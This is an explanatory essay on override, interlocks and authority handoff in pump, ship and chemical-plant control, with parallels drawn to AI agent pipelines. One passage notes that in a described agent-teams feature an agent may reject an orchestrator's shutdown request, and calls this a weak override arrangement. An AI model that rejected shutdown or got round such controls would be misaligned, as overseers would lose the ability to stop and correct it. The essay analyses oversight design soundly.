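# Override and Authority Handoff in Industrial and Automotive Control, and What Carries Over to AI Pipelines

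## Who commands the actuator: the background

Automatic controllers run factories, power stations, cars and, more recently, software built from AI agents. People need ways to take control from a controller, act in its place, and give control back. A pump that keeps a water tank at a set level is a simple example of automatic control. Customers draw water at an unpredictable rate, and a sensor measures the level. An operator has chosen the level the tank should hold, say 200 centimetres, which engineers call the setpoint. The controller, a small computer or, in older plants, a box of relays, compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends a command to the pump's motor. The motor is the actuator, the part that acts on the world.

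A tank of this kind is also a teaching example in the US Department of Energy's *Instrumentation and Control Module 7 Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, with a supply valve in place of the pump. The simplest controller has two outputs, fully on and fully off, and under it the level cycles above and below the setpoint. A proportional controller is gentler. It commands a pump speed of

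u = u₀ + K(r − y),

where r is the setpoint, y the measured level, u₀ the speed that suits an average day, and K the gain, meaning how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Take u₀ as 50% of full speed and K as one percentage point per centimetre. A level of 190 centimetres then gives a speed of 60%. If customers draw so heavily that the pump needs 60% merely to keep up, the level settles at 190 and stays there, an error known as offset. Many controllers remove the offset with an integral term, a running sum of past errors, so that the command depends on the controller's history as well as on the present level. Level control in practice runs, according to IEEE's *Level control*, from float switches to continuous loops of this latter sort.

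In automatic mode, the controller's command drives the pump. In manual mode, the operator sets the speed with a knob, and the pump no longer responds to the controller. The Department of Energy gives a reason for each mode. Operators with many readings to watch cannot make every correction by hand, so most systems run automatically once conditions are normal. But operators are still responsible for the plant in automatic mode, and if automatic control fails, "the operator must be able to take over".

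The word "manual" doesn't specify where the command comes from. *Clear Up Your HOA Confusion* (Alexander, 2016) reports that the control engineer Josh Niemi distinguishes the location of control from its mode. The location can be the motor's own starter, buttons nearby, or a distant computer. The mode is either a fixed value from an operator or a rule that responds to the process. Someone in a control room who types in a pump speed of 30% is therefore controlling the pump both remotely and manually.

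### Four acts that people call override

Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 150 centimetres while the real level climbs. The controller computes an error of 50 centimetres and runs the pump at 100%. Four different interventions are available, and people call all of them "overrides".

The operator can replace the controller's command by switching to manual and setting the pump to 30%. This works no matter how wrong the sensor is, because the controller's output no longer reaches the motor.

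The operator can instead change the controller's goal. Lowering the setpoint to 140 brings the commanded speed to 40%, which may or may not be slow enough. The controller still commands the speed and calculates it from a false measurement, so the size of the reduction depends on a faulty calculation.

A safety device can block the command. A float switch near the rim, wired into the motor's power supply, cuts the power at 230 centimetres, whatever the controller commands and whether or not anyone is watching. The Department of Energy describes similar devices on motor-driven valves. Limit switches shut off the motor when the valve reaches a given position, and torque limiters shut it off when the turning force reaches a given value.

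A person can also stop everything with one button. Whether that helps depends on the state it leaves the system in. A stopped pump cannot overfill the tank, but customers will empty it, and if the tank also feeds fire hydrants, the stop replaces one danger with another. Someone has to choose in advance what engineers call a safe state, a condition the system can enter and remain in without causing harm. Many air-powered valves, for example, have a spring that opens or closes them if the air supply fails, and the designer chooses which.

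The EU AI Act draws part of the same distinction in its rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate clause requires that they be able to intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A person may need either ability without the other.

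Strictly, an override is a command from a person or a safety device that takes effect in place of the controller's. An authority handoff is a change in who commands the actuator, either between a person and a machine, in either direction, or between two machines. Switching to manual is a handoff to the operator. Changing the setpoint is often useful, but it is neither an override nor a handoff. The float switch can override the controller to stop the pump, but it does not take over control of the level.

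Handoff also includes giving control back, which is easy to overlook because the word "override" tends to suggest only taking it. Say a technician repairs the sensor after two hours. The operator has been running the pump at 30%, but the controller now computes 45%, so the pump jumps from 30% to 45% when control switches back. This happens even though there was nothing wrong with the operator's decision to take over or with the repaired controller. The Department of Energy calls the jump a "bump" and warns that it can cause large swings in the process and possibly damage the equipment.

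### Four patterns

Engineers have settled on several arrangements for these acts, and four are relevant here. A hand-off-auto switch has three positions, which let a person run a device directly, stop it, or leave it to the automatic controller. The "off" in the name refers to the stop position, not to a handoff.

Bumpless transfer means switching between manual and automatic control without a jump in the command to the actuator. It concerns the moment of handoff and does not settle who should be in control.

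Lane-keeping assist steers a car to hold it between the lane markings. In driver-torque override, the system yields when the driver applies more than a set torque to the steering wheel. The driver needs no separate switch to take over, because the steering wheel, the ordinary control, also serves as the override.

An interlock is a condition enforced by equipment outside the normal control decision. It is either a permissive, which must hold before a machine can start, or a trip, which forces the machine to stop. The float switch at the rim of the tank is a trip. Where the hazard is serious, designers use several layers of protection.

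### Fixed and inspectable controllers

Engineers developed these patterns for controllers that are both fixed and inspectable, two properties that are easy to confuse. A controller is fixed if its rule for turning inputs into commands does not change during use or in response to an override. It is inspectable if an engineer can read its rule and internal state, and set them where needed.

A household thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature drops to the value on the dial and off when the house is warm enough. Anyone can predict what it will do next, and repeated manual interventions don't change the rule.

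A frozen neural network, whose weights its developers no longer change after training, is fixed but hard to inspect. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a non-binding discussion paper, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An engineer can read a look-up table line by line, but cannot read a large classifier that way. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, complains that regulators now assess "black-box" networks with billions of parameters through procedures designed for catheters and leg braces. A tester can run a locked network on the same scan a thousand times, get the same answer each time,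 and still not know the rule that produced it. Conversely, a controller that retunes its own gain and displays the current value can be inspected but is not fixed.

A language-model agent is a harder case. It is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in its output. The model's weights may stay frozen, but its context grows. The context is the text the model receives at each call, including the instructions, the earlier steps, the results of each action and any corrections from a person. The agent can therefore act differently in the same situation in the third hour than it did in the first. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* advises programmers to give each agent a narrow, clean context, so that an agent working on tests does not also have a three-hour planning discussion in its context. This is one engineer's working advice, not a measurement, but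 it presupposes that the accumulated context changes how well the agent works.

Such an agent might even count as locked under the FDA's wording, provided that "input" means the whole context and the software does not choose randomly among the model's possible outputs. The pump controller with an integral term raises the same question, because it can give different commands at the same water level. But its history is a single number, and an engineer can read that number, calculate its effect on the next command, and overwrite it. A person can also read and edit an agent's context, which is often in plain English, but reading it does not give them a way to calculate the next action. The practical difference for anyone who has to override the agent is that the correction becomes part of the text on which later actions are based, so in that sense the agent is not fixed even if its weights stay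 the same.

### An AI pipeline

An AI pipeline joins several such agents with ordinary programs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a current example, an experimental feature of the company's programming assistant that is off by default. Suppose a developer asks it to repair a website's login page. One session acts as the orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the "team lead". It splits the job into tasks on a shared list and starts two agents, one to change the code and one to test it. The testing task depends on the coding task, so the software prevents agents from claiming it until the coding task is complete. The agents have separate contexts and exchange messages through mailbox files.

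Both models change the code only through tool calls, structured requests to edit a file or run a command, which ordinary software then carries out. The tool call is the actuator, the developer's request is the setpoint, and the test results are the measurement. If the tests fail, the orchestrator receives the failure as text and replans. It might reopen the coding task or start a third agent to look for the cause. An orchestrator can thus revise the list of steps, whereas a pump controller only adjusts one command by one rule.

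All four acts have counterparts in AI pipelines. A developer who edits the file personally replaces the command, and one who messages an agent to redirect its approach changes the goal. A hook, which is a script that runs at set points in the work, can prevent an agent from marking a task complete. Pressing a single key stops an agent. The orchestrator can also send an agent a shutdown request, which the agent may approve or reject with an explanation. The name "plan approval request" can be misleading, because when an agent that has been planning sends one to the orchestrator, the software approves it on arrival without the orchestrator reviewing it. The agent's edits and commands are still subject to separate permission checks.

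How much a model may do varies between pipelines and can vary between actions within one pipeline, so the question of who commands the actuator has to be asked for each action. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which language models help to run computing services spread across data centres and devices nearer the user. It divides the work into observing, interpreting, planning, validating, selecting, authorising, acting and monitoring, and examines who has the right to proceed at each step. Usually the models interpret evidence and propose plans, while other components check feasibility, authorise and execute. In one system, the model proposes schedules and a conventional optimiser refines them under resource limits. In another, the model can invoke repairs itself, but only through a restricted interface on which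 engineers can require human approval for particular actions.

Wu and colleagues also use "handoff" for any point at which a model's output passes to the next component, whether or not authority passes with it. This usage is common in work on AI agents, where a handoff is often just a summary or plan that one agent leaves for another. An authority handoff is narrower because it changes who commands the tool calls.

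### What transfer depends on

To judge whether an override pattern carries over to an AI pipeline, it is better to examine what the pattern assumes about the system it overrides than to match parts by name, such as a stop key to a stop button. A hand-off-auto switch seems to assume little about the controller's internal workings, but it does assume that the switch sits on every path from the controller to the actuator. An agent that can reach the same file through two different tools may break that assumption. Bumpless transfer assumes much more, because the inactive controller has to adjust its internal state to match the command in force, which engineers call tracking. Someone must therefore know what that state is and how to set it. Driver-torque override assumes that the person and the machine act on one shared quantity, so that a stronger push has a clear meaning. An interlock assumes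 that somebody can define the dangerous condition in advance and measure it without relying on the controller.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these assumptions, and they are useful for different questions. Standards, laws and handbooks record accepted practice. The rule that an operator must be able to take over manually is long-standing, but it includes no figure for how often operators succeed in time. Product documentation similarly gives the maker's account of what a feature does in a particular version.

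A proof that a transfer of control is smooth covers every case that meets its assumptions, which might include a known linear controller and an accurate measurement. It gives no assurance about cases that violate them, such as a tank with a stuck sensor.

Experiments measure what people or programs do, usually on a short task under conditions the experimenters chose. A driver who corrects a steering fault in a simulator may do worse on a real road after months of uneventful driving, and results from testing one language model may not hold for its successor.

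Accident reports, by contrast, describe real settings, often in excellent detail. A single investigation is enough to establish that a sequence of failures can happen, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the uneventful handoffs that would also have to be counted.

AI pipelines are also harder to evaluate because tests differ in what they count as success. For example, a repair can run exactly as ordered and still leave the service down. Wu and colleagues separate evaluations that check whether a model's output is well formed, whether its decision was good, whether the system carried out the action, and whether the service recovered. They found little evidence at production scale.

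## Engineering practice: hand-off-auto switches and rules on who is in control

Much of what a hand-off-auto switch can guarantee depends on how it is wired. The simplest controller for the tank pump described earlier only turns the motor on or off.

### The circuit, contact by contact

Eaton's *Basic Wiring for Motor Contol* (2007) explains that a motor starter contains two circuits. The power circuit carries the heavy current from the supply, through the starter's main contacts, to the motor. The control circuit carries a small current through a magnet coil, often at a lower voltage (for example, 120 volts for a 480-volt motor). Current in the coil closes the main contacts and the motor runs. When that current stops, the contacts open and the motor stops. Whoever can complete or break the control circuit therefore controls the motor.

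The control circuit runs from one supply line, L1, to another, L2, with the selector switch between L1 and the coil. In Hand, the switch connects L1 directly to the coil. In Auto, it connects them through a contact operated by an automatic device, such as a thermostat, a float switch or the output relay of a controller. In Off, the switch opens both paths, so no current can reach the coil. From the coil, the current returns to L2 through a contact on the overload relay. This relay senses the heat from the excessive current that a jammed or overworked motor draws, and opens its contact before damage occurs.

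The whole circuit amounts to one rule:

coil on = overload contact closed AND [Hand OR (Auto AND controller's contact closed)]

The controller appears only once in the expression, inside the bracket with Auto. In Hand or Off, the motor behaves the same whether the controller's contact is open, closed or chattering. An operator can therefore stop the pump by turning the switch to Off, even if a stuck level sensor is making the controller signal for water continuously. The selector comes before the controller's contact on the diagram, nearer to L1, but after it in the order of command, because the selector determines whether the contact has any effect.

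A pump left in Hand restarts by itself when power returns after an outage. Eaton warns that any switch that stays where someone puts it allows a motor to do this, with no protection for people nearby. A start button avoids the problem because the starter keeps its own coil circuit closed through an auxiliary contact after someone presses the button. That contact opens when the power fails, so someone has to press the button again. Designers who worry about unattended restarts can put such a button in the Hand branch, or fit a spring that returns the selector to Off when the operator lets go.

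The order of the switch positions is also a design decision. In *HOA Switch*, a discussion thread on Mike Holt's forum for electricians, one contributor describes an operator who is running a pump in Hand, finds a leaking gasket and stops the pump at a local button. The selector on the main panel is still in Hand. If its positions ran Hand, Auto, Off, turning it to Off would take it through Auto, and if the tank was low the pump would start and spray fluid. Putting Off in the middle prevents this, but it makes every change between Hand and Auto pass through Off, so another contributor prefers Hand, Auto, Off where operators want a smooth change. A compromise in the thread is to use two switches, one for on and off and one for hand and auto. None of the contributors knows of a standard that specifies the order.

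### What still acts in Hand

The overload relay protects the motor in both Hand and Auto because its contact is on the wire that both branches share. This placement is the general convention. Teaching slides from the University of Florida show overload contacts between the starter coil and L2 in all line diagrams, and *Combination Starters*, a page from a construction manual, also always places them there.

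Interlocks have no such settled place. Suppose a designer adds the float switch at the rim of the tank to the control circuit. It can go on the shared stretch:

coil on = overload AND rim switch AND [Hand OR (Auto AND controller)]

Or it can go in the automatic branch:

coil on = overload AND [Hand OR (Auto AND controller AND rim switch)]

Both circuits use the same parts and behave identically in Auto, so testing in Auto cannot distinguish them. In Hand, a rim switch on the shared stretch still stops the pump at 230 centimetres, but one in the automatic branch has no effect, so the tank overflows.

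Practitioners report both arrangements. A contributor to the *HOA Switch* thread worked at a plant where Hand bypassed every interlock except the overload relay. Another has seen machines that kept some interlocks in Hand, such as a requirement that an oil pump be running, and factory-built panels where Hand bypassed even the overload protection. These are a few people's recollections, so they don't establish how common each arrangement is, but they show that an operator can't tell from the word "Hand" on a panel which protections remain.

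A water plant illustrates the case for keeping interlocks in force. In *Automation 101*, an engineer's column, Brake (2014) describes a pump that feeds reverse-osmosis filters, which chlorine destroys. A sensor detects chlorinated water and diverts it to a drain. In Hand, the low-level switch in the supply tank no longer stops the pump, so the pump can run the tank dry, and an operator who misses a high chlorine reading can send the water straight into the filters. Brake's point is that a pump in Hand is still part of the physical process even though it is out of the control circuit.

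Brake proposes a different Hand setting, in which the controller cannot start the pump and a person can start it only while the existing sensors report acceptable conditions. A red or green light beside the pump shows whether it can be started, and a screen lists the reason for any refusal. An operator who wants to run the motor for a split second to check its direction can read the screen and then override the alarm with a button. He calls this arrangement fail-safe and points out that it needs no new sensors and only a little programming.

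Brake's design puts the sensors and the program back between the person and the motor, a drawback he does not discuss. If an operator takes over because a sensor is stuck, the supervised Hand will block the start, and the override button is just another input to the same program. At the plant in the forum thread, the reactors' cooling-water pumps had a Hand position so that operators could run them if process control failed. Brake's design would suit those pumps badly, though his filters do need some checks in Hand. The choice depends on whether the operator or the automatic system is more likely to make a mistake in that place, or would make the more serious one.

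For some hazards, the law requires safety interlocks to work even in manual mode. eCFR's *Requirements for Specific Types of Automated Vital Systems*, part of the US rules for ship machinery, requires every main boiler to have automatic safety trips "regardless of intended mode of operation". The trips must shut the fuel valves within four seconds of detecting very low water, too little air for combustion or loss of flame at all burners, even while an engineer runs the boiler by hand from controls at its front. A designer can do the same with a pump by placing the one or two interlocks that guard against serious harm on the part of the circuit that Hand and Auto share, and leaving the rest in the automatic branch. Where Hand does disable an interlock, turning the switch to Hand is in effect a bypass, and plants otherwise manage bypasses through permits and time limits.

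### When the switch is only an input

Some newer starters have no wire from the Hand contact to the coil. Schneider Electric's *Can you configure a TeSys Island starter to function with HOA?* explains how to imitate the switch on a range of starters controlled over a network by a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs much of a plant. The installer connects the selector to two inputs of the starter system. A signal on the Manual Mode Override input makes the starter's program ignore the PLC, and a signal on the Local Forward input makes the program run the motor.

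| Position | Hardwired: hand contact | Hardwired: auto contact | Schneider Electric: Manual Mode Override | Schneider Electric: Local Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | closed | open | signal | signal |
| Off | open | open | signal | no signal |
| Auto | open | closed | no signal | no signal |

An operator who turns the knob sees the same behaviour in both designs, but Off depends on different things in each. In the hardwired circuit, Off leaves the coil with no source of current. The software version needs a program to read the switch and respond correctly, so Off works only if that program is running, has no error that affects the response, and someone enabled local control when configuring the starter. If a later configuration omits that setting, turning the switch has no effect.

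The difference is clearest when a wire comes loose. In the hardwired control circuit, a break anywhere on the path to the coil stops the motor. In the software version, the switch sends a signal in Off but not in Auto. If the Manual Mode Override wire comes loose while the switch is in Off, the program receives the same inputs as in Auto, and the PLC can start the motor. Requiring the signal for Auto instead would make this failure safer. If the main contacts in the hardwired circuit weld together, the motor keeps running after the coil loses power, but an engineer can find that fault with a meter, without knowing anything about a program.

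Software selection can still be trustworthy if the starter's program is fixed and preferably inspectable, conditions that a hardwired switch does not need. An engineer can try the three positions, disconnect each wire in turn and record what the motor does, and the results will hold until someone changes that program. The PLC does not have to be fixed or inspectable, because the starter's program is separate and determines whether the PLC's commands take effect. The arrangement is much weaker if the controller being overridden determines whether the switch takes effect, as with the shutdown request in Anthropic's agent teams, which an agent may approve or reject.

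### Off is not isolation

In either design, turning the switch to Off is not enough to protect a mechanic who has to reach inside the pump, because the supply is still live up to the starter's main contacts and anyone passing the panel can turn the switch back on.

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US federal rule 29 CFR 1910.147, applies to servicing and maintenance in which an unexpected start could injure someone. It requires an energy isolating device, a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a manually operated circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a valve in a pipe. Push buttons, selector switches "and other control circuit type devices are not energy isolating devices". J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, a guide for safety managers, uses the same definition to exclude power switches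 and emergency stops.

The procedure has a fixed order. The worker shuts the machine down in the normal way, opens every device that isolates it from energy, and fastens a lock to each one. Each lock must identify the person who applied it. The worker then relieves any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe, and checks that the machine is isolated before starting work. If a device cannot take a lock, the employer may use a warning tag, but OSHA requires training on the limits of tags, including that they restrain nothing physically and "may evoke a false sense of security". Before anyone removes the locks and restores energy, workers must inspect the area, clear away loose items and make sure that the machine is intact.

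The Hand position can help with the check. At the plant where Hand bypassed everything but the overload relay, workers ran the machine in Hand to see that it moved, locked out the starter, and then tried Hand again to confirm that nothing happened. The bypass makes sense here because a motor blocked by an interlock looks just like a motor without power, and a worker who confused the two could be seriously injured. Most of these switches sprang back to the centre on release, and where a variable-speed drive fed the motor, Hand ran it at only 15 hertz, a quarter of the US mains frequency.

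### Where control is, and how it works

When a motor has a single switch beside it, "Hand" means both that control is at the starter and that a person is exercising it. Large plants often have several switches for the same device, which makes the word ambiguous. Niemi, the engineer whose distinction between location and mode Alexander reports, asks what happens if one switch is in Hand and another in Auto. The answer depends on the wiring and can't be read from the labels. If the two switches feed the coil in parallel, either can run the pump, and turning one to Off does not stop it.

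Niemi recommends choosing the label by what the switch selects. A switch between control at the device and control from a distant computer should read local-off-remote or hand-off-remote. A switch between a fixed value set by an operator and a value that follows the process should read manual-off-auto. He advises against labels that mix the two, such as local-off-auto, and against multiple switches with redundant labels, unless a very specific application demands them. With local-off-auto, someone who turns the switch away from Local learns only that the pump is now in "Auto". A colleague in the control room may already have set a fixed speed, in which case the pump will hold it however low the tank gets.

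"Off" has the same double meaning in his scheme. As a location, it means no place may control the device. As a mode, it means the device has power but nothing is currently controlling it, which is another reason not to mistake "off" for isolation. Niemi's advice comes from working experience, and Alexander doesn't report how many mistakes occurred before and after relabelling. The argument doesn't depend on those counts, because a single label can't show two separate facts unless they always change together.

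### Ships: one place in control at a time

On a ship, an officer on the bridge, an engineer in the control room and another beside the engine may each have a lever for the same propeller. British ship-construction regulations permit remote control of the propulsion machinery from only one location at a time, and they require every location to have an indicator showing which one is in control. They allow transfer between the bridge and the machinery spaces only from the machinery space or the main machinery control room, so the bridge cannot take control back on its own. The propeller's thrust must not change significantly when control moves.

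Each of these provisions prevents a different failure. Limiting control to one location prevents contradictory commands, but people need the indicator to know which location has control. A crew's confusion on this point contributed to the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017. Restricting where transfers can be made gives final authority to the people closest to the machinery. The thrust requirement specifies a result and lets the designer choose the method. Its aim is the same as that of bumpless transfer, but compliance depends on thrust at the propeller rather than on the command sent to the engine.

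The US ship rules in the eCFR also rank the control locations. Any vessel with remote propulsion control must also have a manual control at the equipment itself, and that location must be "capable of overriding, and of operating independent of, all remote and automatic" locations. Independence is the harder requirement to meet, because an engine-room lever that sent its command through the same computer as the bridge's lever might override the bridge in normal operation but fail when the computer did. Where a main propulsion system has both remote and local control, the rules also require interlocks on the transfer between them. The ship's instruments must show which location is in control.

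British guidance on high-speed craft, *Remote control, alarm and safety systems*, instead recommends that only the station taking charge be able to make the transfer where stations outside the operating compartment can also control propulsion. This prevents anyone from transferring control to an empty station, because someone there has to act to take it. The guidance also calls for two-way voice communication between all the stations so that people can agree on a transfer before making it. A fault in the remote system, including a damaged cable, should not affect local control once someone has selected it.

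The rules also differ on what should happen when control fails. On ships with remote propulsion control, British and US rules both require the engine to hold its last speed and direction until someone takes over locally, with alarms to summon them. The British rules allow an exception where the design makes this impracticable, and the US rules also let an operator end the hold by tripping the engine. On high-speed craft, a failure of the control system or of the transfer should bring the craft to low speed. The rules probably differ because a large ship that loses thrust in a narrow channel may also lose much of its steering, while a fast, light craft that nobody controls is most dangerous at full speed. Holding the last command is defensible only where that command is likely to stay reasonable for a few minutes.

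International practice is less settled than these texts suggest. CIMAC's *Industry bodies ask IACS to harmonize propulsion control changeover rules* (2026) reports a joint appeal by four maritime organisations to the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members write technical rules for ships and check compliance. The four say that SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, does not explicitly define who ranks above whom when propulsion control moves between bridge and control room. Classification societies, and even individual projects, therefore use different hierarchies.

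The organisations' example of a good handoff is recovery from a blackout. The control room temporarily takes over propulsion so that engineers can stabilise the electrical system faster, then returns it to the bridge. The organisations fear that crews who move between sister ships with different rules will make more mistakes. They give no incident figures, so this is expert opinion from bodies with an interest in uniform rules. It is consistent with the assumptions behind the rules, though, since an indicator is of limited use to someone who expects the transfer to work differently.

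### What the pattern assumes

A hand-off-auto switch can work with a faulty controller, but it makes demands on the surroundings.

A hand-off-auto switch must sit on every path to the actuator, and later work on the plant can add a path that bypasses it. If someone wires a second selector in parallel, or installs a spare starter during a repair and never removes it, the motor can run while the panel reads Off. The switch position doesn't show this, so someone has to trace the wiring, and do so again after every modification.

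There must also be a person who can run the device by hand. In Hand, that person does the controller's job and the job of any interlock that Hand disables. For a pump that fills a tank, this may only require watching the level, but the operator in Brake's water plant must watch the supply tank, the valves and the chlorine reading at once. The US ship rules require the manual control location to have speed and direction controls, a guarded trip that stops the machinery, indicators for shaft speed and direction of thrust, and a means of passing orders. A developer can replace one edit by an AI agent without much trouble, but taking over a job that several agents have shared for hours would require comparable instruments.

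Finally, the controller needs a signal that it has been switched out, and the basic circuit doesn't provide one. Suppose a technician turns the tank pump to Off for a repair. The level falls, and the controller keeps sending start commands that no longer reach the motor. It may raise a false alarm, or start a standby pump that feeds a pipe the technician has opened. If the controller has an integral term, that term grows throughout the repair and distorts its commands afterwards.

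The usual remedy is an inexpensive extra contact on the selector that reports its position to other equipment. On the reactor cooling pumps in the forum thread, such a contact also set the temperature mixing valve to cooling water only when an operator switched the pump to hand, so that the valve did not keep following a control system that might have failed. A similar contact can signal to the controller that it is no longer in control, but this helps only if someone has decided what the controller should do with that information while it waits.

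## Safety standards: interlocks, trips and bypasses

A float switch that cuts the power to a pump is a single layer of protection. A chemical plant may have several layers around one vessel, and engineers have to decide in advance which takes priority when two conflict.

In this example, a chemical flows slowly into a closed reactor, reacts with the contents and gives off heat. An agitator stirs the mixture, and cold water in a surrounding jacket carries the heat away. If the cooling fails while the feed continues, the mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and gives off still more heat. Engineers call this a runaway reaction. The temperatures in the table are illustrative.

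| Layer | What it does on the reactor | Prevails over | Gives way to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | adjusts the cooling water to hold 80°C | nothing | an operator in manual, and every layer below |
| Alarm and operator | at 90°C an alarm sounds and the operator closes the feed valve | the controller | interlocks and trips, if the operator wants to keep feeding |
| Process interlock | keeps the feed valve shut unless the agitator is turning and cooling water is flowing | the controller, and an operator who tries to open the valve | the safety system, or an authorised bypass |
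| Safety instrumented system | at 105°C, on its own thermometer, closes a second feed valve | the controller, the operator and the process interlocks | an authorised bypass |
| Emergency stop | one press of a button stops the feed | every command to run | nothing, until someone resets it |
| Relief valve | opens at a set pressure and vents the vessel into a catch tank | acts on the pressure itself, not on any command | nothing, unless someone blocks it |

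The ordinary controller ranks lowest. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on control systems at major-hazard sites treats a controller failure as one of the causes of an accident and does not count the controller as protection against one.

An alarm relies on a person to act, so the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve that the person closes all have to work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* credits this chain with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, meaning a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state. For alarms at that level, HSE's control-system guidance recommends a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant".

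Process interlocks take precedence over the operator. HSE defines them as preventing hazardous actions by either an operator or the control system. Ships are an exception, because a crew may need to keep the engine running even at the risk of damaging it. The US Coast Guard's *46 CFR Part 62* therefore requires manual alternate controls to include a means of overriding automatic controls and interlocks. It also forbids an automatic trip that would stop the ship's propulsion if a control that limits the machinery would be a safe alternative.

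The emergency stop returns the highest authority to a person, but only for stopping. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires the function to override all others in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as fire suppression. A single human action must trigger it, and nobody should have to consider the consequences first. On the reactor, these requirements rule out a button that cuts all power, because the agitator and the cooling have to keep running. The standard covers machinery, and process plants usually call the equivalent function emergency shutdown.

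Whether an operator can override the automatic system therefore depends largely on the action. An operator can override every automatic layer to stop the feed, but only the controller to start it or keep it going.

The relief valve is not part of this ranking. Pressure opens it by pushing against a spring, so a faulty program cannot hold it shut. A closed valve in the pipe beneath it can still keep the pressure from reaching it.

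### Permissives, trips and latches

The interlock on the feed valve is a permissive, so if the cooling water stops and then returns, the permission returns too. HSE describes interlocks as self-resetting by nature, but advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification.

A trip therefore needs a memory, which engineers call a latch. Its rule is

tripped = danger present OR (tripped a moment ago AND nobody has pressed reset)

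When the reactor reaches 105°C, the first term becomes true and the second feed valve closes. Pressing reset at 106°C has no effect, because the first term is still true. When the mixture cools to 95°C, the first term becomes false, but the second term keeps the trip in force. Without the latch, the valve would reopen as soon as the temperature dropped below 105°C. The plant would then keep adding chemical in bursts to a reactor with failed cooling, and nobody would have to find the fault.

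Resetting the trip and restarting the machine are separate acts:

running = not tripped AND (start pressed OR running a moment ago)

The trip makes the condition "running a moment ago" false, so a reset permits the machine to run, but it stays still until someone presses start. ISO 13850 sets out the same sequence for emergency stops. The stop remains in force until someone resets it by hand, no start command works in the meantime, and the reset "shall not initiate machine start up". The standard refers to a companion standard, IEC 60204-1, for the electrical design. The Coast Guard also requires a manual reset after an automatic trip before the equipment runs again.

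If the selector is left in Hand, resetting the stop restarts the motor, which breaks this rule. The motor also restarts when power returns after an outage. The separate start button described earlier prevents both restarts.

It also matters where the reset happens. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says ISO 13850 allows a reset only at the device that someone pressed, not from a central control room, and only after the hazard has gone. Someone standing at the machine is more likely to notice a colleague still reaching into it.

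### Listing the dangers in advance

A trip can act only on a condition someone has identified, at a threshold someone has chosen. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the process-industry standard better known as IEC 61511, therefore starts with hazard and risk analysis. Analysts then assign safety functions to layers before engineers specify and design the safety system.

In HSE's account of the method, the analysts identify each hazard and what could set it off, estimate how likely and how severe it is, and compare the result with a tolerable level of risk. The gap determines how reliable the protection must be. For the reactor, part of the resulting list might be:

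| Dangerous condition | What to measure | Action | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling lost | flow of cooling water | close the feed | no feed, agitator running |
| Mixture no longer stirred | torque on the agitator | close the feed | no feed, cooling at maximum |
| Runaway beginning | temperature | close the feed and inject an inhibitor | reaction stopped |

HSE recommends the first two measurements because they reveal the failure directly. An agitator that has lost its blades still turns at the right speed, but it takes less torque. A cooling pump can run without moving any water, such as when a valve in the pipe is shut.

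The safe state after a failure depends on the equipment. In the Coast Guard's table of preferred states, a burner valve closes, but a cooling-water valve opens or stays where it is. HSE recommends actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose power, whereas the Coast Guard forbids loss of the normal power supply from setting off a safety trip, unless tripping is the safe state. These rules seem to conflict because they address different situations. HSE's advice is meant for plant that is safest with its valves shut, while the Coast Guard has to allow for a ship near rocks, where a shutdown could be dangerous.

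Some safe states also require a continuing supply of material or power. A spring can close a valve without any outside supply, but injecting an inhibitor requires a full tank and something to drive the liquid. HSE therefore treats those supplies as part of the protective system and wants them to be as reliable as the rest of it.

In a podcast episode on the specification clause of IEC 61511, the process-safety consultancy Kenexis describes programmers who receive only a cause-and-effect chart and fill in the missing details at their own discretion. A specification can't protect against a danger the analysts never thought of, but the relief valve may, because it responds to high pressure whatever the cause.

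### Separate sensors, logic and actuators

HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) shows the danger of sharing equipment between control and safety systems. These units recover the petrol vapour that escapes when tankers and ships fill up. In one of them, the control system failed with the inlet and outlet valves open. The overfill protection depended on the same control system, so it failed too. Pressure from the storage tank pushed petrol through the unit and out of its air stack, creating a risk of fire and explosion. The over-temperature protection and the emergency shutdown also relied on the control system, so a single fault could disable all three protections.

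HSE cites two requirements of IEC 61511 against this arrangement. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, designers must keep the safety system separate and independent enough from it to preserve the safety system's reliability. The two systems also may not share a device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

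The rule applies to each part of the chain. Suppose the controller and the safety system share one thermometer, and it sticks at 80°C. If the reactor overheats, the controller won't increase cooling and the safety system won't trip. Giving the safety system its own thermometer removes this shared fault and adds a check, because a difference between the two readings shows that one is wrong.

Duplicating the logic is less effective than it looks. HSE warns that redundant processors of the same design are "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure", where one cause disables them together. Two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake. A relay circuit or a different make of computer gives better protection.

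Actuators need the most attention because HSE finds that they are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. If the feed valve has jammed open and caused the overheating, even a correct trip signal to that valve won't stop the feed. The reactor needs a second valve, preferably one built to shut tightly, because a valve that regulates flow well may not seal.

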